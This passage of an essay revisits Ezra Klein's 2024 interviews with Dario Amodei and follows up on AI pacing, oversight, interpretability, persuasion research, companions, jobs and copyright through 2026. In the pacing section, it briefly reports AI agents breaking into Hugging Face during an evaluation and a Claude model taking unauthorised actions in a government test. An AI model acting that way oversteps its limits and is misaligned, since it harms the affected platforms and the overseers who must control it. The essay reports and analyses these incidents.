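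Amodei has since developed a fuller argument, which he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence on others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but thinks that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. If so, the safety gains from leading don't justify speeding up the field, particularly as Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first.

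Klein's other objection was that AI companies would find it harder to hand over power the longer they waited. He had heard the heads of most of them say that they should not ultimately hold so much power, which reminded him of the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet". Amazon had just put $2.75 billion into Anthropic and would not want the government to nationalise its investment. By the time a handover became urgent, there would be more money at stake, more dependent customers and more famous founders. He thought OpenAI's board had already shown the problem when it removed Sam Altman in 2023. The board had an off switch but could not use it, because the staff could rebuild the company at Microsoft.

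Amodei replied that governments had made industry do what they wanted in the world wars, when companies understood there was an emergency. Klein did not find this comforting, because millions of people died in those wars and in the Covid pandemic.

### The test in 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The incident was close to the lesson without bloodshed that Amodei had hoped for, since nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and the companies reacted.

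Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a government test. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. In September Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown, the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was now helping to build its successors. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had also called for one.

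Anthropic's tests had not established in advance the danger that brought them together. The company concedes that the RSP's thresholds did little to create agreement about risk, because models kept coming close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. A real incident was much more persuasive. This supports both Amodei's hope that people could learn without mass death and Klein's suspicion that something has to go wrong first.

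Since then the companies have slowed their work in several ways, mostly for weeks at a time. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on better ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general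 release of new advanced models.

Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, so investors did not prevent every costly decision, contrary to what Klein's argument might suggest. But the delay is small compared with the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a complete halt of six weeks would lose 12 weeks of progress at the old rate. Anthropic would have to halt for 26 weeks to bring a year's progress back to the old rate, and it has only delayed one stage of training for one model.

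Earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think Anthropic's interest in slowing down was genuine. The later pauses count against the strongest version of that charge, but a company can reverse such decisions when it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead.

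Governments have moved more slowly than companies. Amodei was right that voluntary policies could lead to law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to the RSP within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. These laws mainly make companies publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

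OpenAI's leaders now want something closer to Amodei's original idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. This resembles an industry-wide RSP, which would address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its own promise. Much depends on how the limits would be measured. The proposed measure is perplexity, which Kaplan objects is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

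Amodei has become less open to halting AI development. In 2024 he thought a year's pause in 2027 was probably feasible, but a month before 2027 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He may mean an indefinite halt, since he also writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. He argues that authoritarian states must not reach those capabilities first and that delay does harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Klein discussed the harm of slow progress in his May 2024 episode with James Pethokoukis.

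### Who should control the most powerful models

People sometimes asked Amodei whether he would cure diseases or create a certain kind of society once he had built a machine that could do anything a person can. He told Klein he found the question disturbing: "who do you think you're talking to? Like a king?" He was comfortable with private control for the time being, but thought it would be undemocratic for companies to hold that much power in the end.

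Klein knew of no case in which the private sector had built something so powerful and then handed it over to the public at the height of its power. Amodei suggested that around ASL-4, a company might hand over only the most dangerous or socially sensitive capabilities of its models and keep the rest of its business, but he admitted that he did not know what this would look like. Separating out those capabilities also seems technically awkward, because a model needs largely the same skills to find and fix a security flaw as to exploit it.

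Klein wondered if the government should build its own frontier models. Officials might need that experience to regulate AI well, and might want models for public purposes that no company would serve. Amodei expected some governments to try, but thought it would be hard to spend perhaps $100 billion on a model under government hiring rules. He was more confident that officials should use existing models and adapt them to their own work, to learn the models' strengths and dangers.

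The 2026 accord gives the public more oversight of the models but no control over them. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei now proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under this plan, companies would still build and own the models, but they would no longer be alone in judging whether they are safe.

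Giving the state more power would not remove the problem, because a company and a government can disagree about what is safe or proper. Anthropic, for example, came into conflict with the Pentagon, a dispute that Amodei and his sister Daniela discussed in Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026). Amodei's wartime comparison works best when the company and the government agree on what the emergency requires.

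Anthropic has at least considered the danger that an AI company's leaders could pose. For models that can dramatically speed up research, it recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on use. Anthropic says it has now met that threshold, but these controls are among the recommendations it will not promise to follow alone. It does plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

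### Looking inside the models

Amodei told Klein that a pause would only buy time, which companies would have to use to understand what was going on inside their models. This is the aim of interpretability research, and Klein was unimpressed by its progress. He said researchers had found a few vague relationships inside toy models and could perhaps imagine a way to interpret something with the mind of an inchworm, while companies were trying to build a superintelligence.

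Amodei thought this a little too gloomy. He said researchers were making substantial progress on models from about six months earlier. They had also sometimes found signals inside a model that indicated whether it was stating something true or false, even when its answer gave no clue. They might be able to use such a signal to catch a lie or train the model to be more honest. But he shared Klein's concern that the models were improving faster than the research.

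In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Klein argued that "we're going to slow you down" was a weak political position and that governments should demand better products instead. If Congress required a certain level of interpretability before release, he said, companies would have to slow down because they did not know how to achieve it.

Amodei's list of principles for legislation includes no such requirement, but interpretability has become part of how Anthropic checks its models. The company says it will combine interpretability with adversarial testing in its alignment assessments. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so,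 a model's good behaviour in the situations a company tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in others, and looking inside the model becomes more valuable.

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 could not have taught researchers much about alignment. They could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A pause is therefore more useful now than it was when Klein interviewed him, if researchers can learn from these models before companies replace them with stronger ones.

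## Persuasion, companions, jobs and the web

Klein also asked Amodei about effects that ordinary people might notice well before any model reached a dangerous threshold. He began with persuasion, partly because he considered himself "on some level, a persuasion professional" (*KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*).

### Persuasion

Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* on 9 April 2024, three days before the interview came out, and Klein had read a draft. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Paid participants and Claude models each wrote arguments of about 250 words, and readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one of these arguments. The human arguments were slightly more persuasive than those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, but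 the difference was not statistically significant.

The models wrote essays under four sets of instructions, and the most persuasive essays came from the set that allowed them to invent facts and sources. Amodei remembered these essays scoring just above the human ones. He thought that people normally treat clear, grammatical writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and that this habit fails with AI because its false statements are as polished as its true ones.

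Klein thought the study had removed everything that would make AI persuasion radical. A campaign could give a model someone's search history and use it to argue with that person for as long as necessary, at a scale no campaign could afford with human staff. Amodei completely agreed. Anthropic had also admitted that it tested only single essays and that its human writers weren't experts.

Klein claimed that conversation persuades better than an essay and that personal data makes it more persuasive still. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some participants instead read a 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the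 message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, shifting agreement by around 10 points instead of 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Personal data added much less. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on details such as age and party, and using those details to select its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This is strong evidence against the usual fear of microtargeting, but the experiments didn't test a model that had years of someone's search history or that returned to the same person over months. A conversation also gives a model information about the person, so the measured effect of dialogue may already include some of the tailoring Klein had in mind.

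Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, while moral reframing and other psychological techniques did worse. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that makes many more factual claims may just get more of them wrong, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer false ones.

A year later, the same group compared AI with much better human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

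| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information rather than from special insight into what people find convincing.

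These participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, while a real voter can close the chat window. But the effect extends beyond questionnaires. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Amodei said Anthropic had tried to ban the use of its models for campaigning and lobbying but could not stop other companies or foreign states. The 2025 experiments give him more reason to worry, because even a small model can be made more persuasive. The researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, which raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies also differ in what they allow. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini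 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade people of plainly harmful things, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time. Amodei hoped AI could also strengthen people's scepticism, although he had no clear idea how.

### Companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Klein had been trying several, and one made by Kindroid told him that it loved hiking and was thinking about a trip to Joshua Tree. He mentioned this to Amodei as an example of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. Klein said that most people find it hard to detach themselves completely from the truth, so we are not used to something that does it without effort.

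Klein was less worried about becoming attached to his Kindroid. In The Ezra Klein Show's *'Artificial Intelligence?' No, Collective Intelligence* (2024), he told Holly Herndon that its texts could pass for a person's, but that he never kept going back to it. Unlike a friend, who chooses to spend time with him, the Kindroid had to show up, and he said his total control over the relationship "robs the interaction of meaning".

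Ethan Mollick was more positive about treating chatbots as social partners, at least as a way to get useful answers. According to the notes The New York Times published with his episode, people get more out of any chatbot if they think of it as a relationship rather than a tool. This advice does not imply that a chatbot makes a good friend.

Many people were more interested in companions than Klein was. Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025) put worldwide downloads at roughly half a billion. Downloads don't measure how many people kept using the apps, so Klein's experience may still be common, but even a small share would be a lot of people. Klein later became more concerned. In an excerpt published as Gigafact's *We do not know what it will mean*, he says relationships with AI may be the part of the technology that scares him most, particularly for children.

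Research on loneliness partly supports both sides. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

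The two results are compatible, since a chatbot could comfort someone at first and still leave them more isolated after a month. But Fang and colleagues assigned people different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but not how long to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Neither study lasted long enough to cover the relationships over years that Klein seems to fear.

Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT researchers, argues in Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026) that chatbots that never push back are dangerous. Klein disliked something similar about his Kindroid. He found a friend with no will of its own dull, but someone who is lonely, or 14 years old, might find that very attractive.

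The worst cases involve teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Other families also sued, and in November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that the company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

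The bankruptcy raised the question of who owns a person's confidences when a companion company fails, which Klein and his guests had not discussed. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot (November 2026). In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform, subject to court approval, with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of its former valuation. User data will move with the service, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

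Companions may still have a future. The company's legal troubles were unusual, and people can also confide in general-purpose chatbots, as the participants in the MIT trial did.

### Jobs

Klein wanted tips for using AI in his own work, but Mollick told him that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have a hidden instruction manual" and don't fully know what their systems can do. No company had a list of uses for a writer, a marketer or a teacher, so people in each profession would have to find out for themselves. On another podcast that spring, Coaching for Leaders (2024), Mollick said that many sceptics had spent only an hour or so with a free chatbot. He said that people who used the best systems for long enough usually realised how much of their job the systems could do, and then felt a sense of crisis.

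The advice has held up fairly well. In a 2026 interview with Sana Labs, Mollick was still saying that "nobody knows anything", referring to the AI companies and chief executives he talks to.

At the end of their conversation, Klein raised a reservation about learning by use. People around him used AI to summarise difficult reading and write first drafts, and he believed that much of good thinking happens in those stages. He did not know whether his two young children should use AI a lot or be protected from it. Amodei compared the problem to Google Maps, which he relied on for directions while still needing some sense of the city. When he wrote strategy documents, he came up with the ideas himself and used a model to refine and phrase them. This only partly answers Klein's question about children, because an experienced executive can divide the work that way when he already knows how to come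 up with ideas.

Amodei expected AI to change which skills the economy values rather than replace people one for one. He thought the disruption would start small and grow. He compared it to the move from farming to industry, after which most people no longer worked the land and society had to organise work differently. A guaranteed basic income was the simplest response he could think of, but it would not settle how people find meaning, and he had no full answer.

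A year later, in May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. This doesn't strictly contradict what he told Klein, but in that interview he described a gradual reorganisation with no date, and he was now warning of a possible crisis.

No such crisis has happened yet. HRD America (December 2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. The unemployment rate would have to be two and a half times as high to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range.

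But the overall rate could easily miss the group he was talking about. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement...*, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Suppose these workers made up 1% of the labour force. If 19% of them lost their jobs and could not find others, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

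France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. That would hurt new graduates long before any mass unemployment appeared, and could leave employers short of experienced people later.

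It is hard to blame AI for all of this, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022 and the models of that period could do little office work without help. Other changes, such as higher interest rates, may have hit the same occupations. The figures fit the early part of Amodei's 2024 account, in which disruption starts small, better than his 2025 warning, but most of the period that warning covers is still to come.

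### The web and creators' rights

Nilay Patel made a more immediate prediction about the web. He told Klein that if AI made the supply of material on the big platforms infinite, recommendation algorithms, people's ability to tell real from false, and the internet's business models would all "break down completely", according to The New York Times's episode notes. In remarks quoted in *The Art of Work in the Age of AI Production*, a post on the blog Kottke.org, he also argued that individuals who select things for an audience would become more valuable, especially with an institution to protect their integrity.

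AI-written text did flood the web. The marketing firm Graphite (2025) ran a sample of web articles through an AI detector and estimated that about half of new ones were mainly machine-written, though the share had stopped growing. Detectors make mistakes, so the exact figure is doubtful. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. If that is roughly right, much of the new material reaches almost nobody, and at least one large filter, Google search, was damaged less than Patel expected. Many people still dislike the result. Klein returned to "A.I. slop" in The Ezra Klein Show's *We Didn't Ask for This Internet* (2026), with the writers Cory Doctorow and Tim Wu.

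Patel looks more accurate about business models, but the main damage seems to come from something else, which Klein described to Amodei a week later. An AI search product reads a website and gives the user the answer, so the user never visits the site, sees its advertisements or considers subscribing. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that did not. Some of the difference may reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Google has since gone further, with a search bar that gives AI-written answers instead of links, the subject of On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*

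Klein pointed out that AI companies would suffer too if journalism became unprofitable, because they need new, reliable information. Amodei suggested that users could pay for searches and that some of the money could go to whoever made the content. He also imagined newspapers licensing their archives so that readers could talk to them. In May 2025 The New York Times, Klein's employer, agreed to license its articles to Amazon for use in AI products. A large newspaper can negotiate such a deal much more easily than a small website.

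Amodei was more confident about copyright law. Klein said that Claude imitated his writing quite well, presumably because it had been trained on his work, and that nobody had paid him. Amodei answered that models should not reproduce copyrighted text word for word, but that training resembles how a person learns from experience. He expected courts to find training transformative enough to count as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

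The first major test involved his own company. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, and like Amodei he compared it to human learning. But Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over how it had obtained the books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

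Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district cast doubt on it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors whose pirated books Meta had used, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. This legal injury resembles the flood Patel described. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce.

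Klein told Herndon that his own book and his wife's were in Meta's pirated collection. He wanted to be paid for his book's inclusion but didn't want it left out, because an AI model might become one of the main ways people encountered his work. Copyright law mostly lets him either permit or refuse the use of his work, and Herndon wanted an option in between.

She had already shared her work this way through her project Holly+, which let anyone make music with a model of her voice. Sales of some of the results brought in a small profit. With her partner Mat Dryhurst and two others, she had also founded Spawning, a company that was building a standard way for people to opt out of AI training. She thought that once opting out was normal, developers could train their basic models on public-domain material and pay artists who opted in to further training. Spawning had just announced Source.Plus,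 a large collection of public-domain data for training those basic models. She was also recording choirs across Britain for an exhibition in London that October. The choirs' members would join a trust that negotiated over the use of their voices.

Klein found this idealistic. People had put up with surveillance and hostile social media platforms for years, and he was amazed by the power of the "what are you going to do" impulse. So far, opt-out has made more progress than opt-in. European law lets rights holders exclude their work from commercial data mining, and AI developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice commit to respecting machine-readable refusals. Opting out does little about works that developers have already used, and it puts the burden on the artist.

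Herndon still makes her own voice available, and Scientific American describes custom models that let anyone perform as her. She can set the terms because she made the models and chose the training data. Most authors in the *Bartz* settlement learned only afterward that a company had used their books. Their $3,000 is compensation for piracy, and they get no continuing share of what Claude earns.
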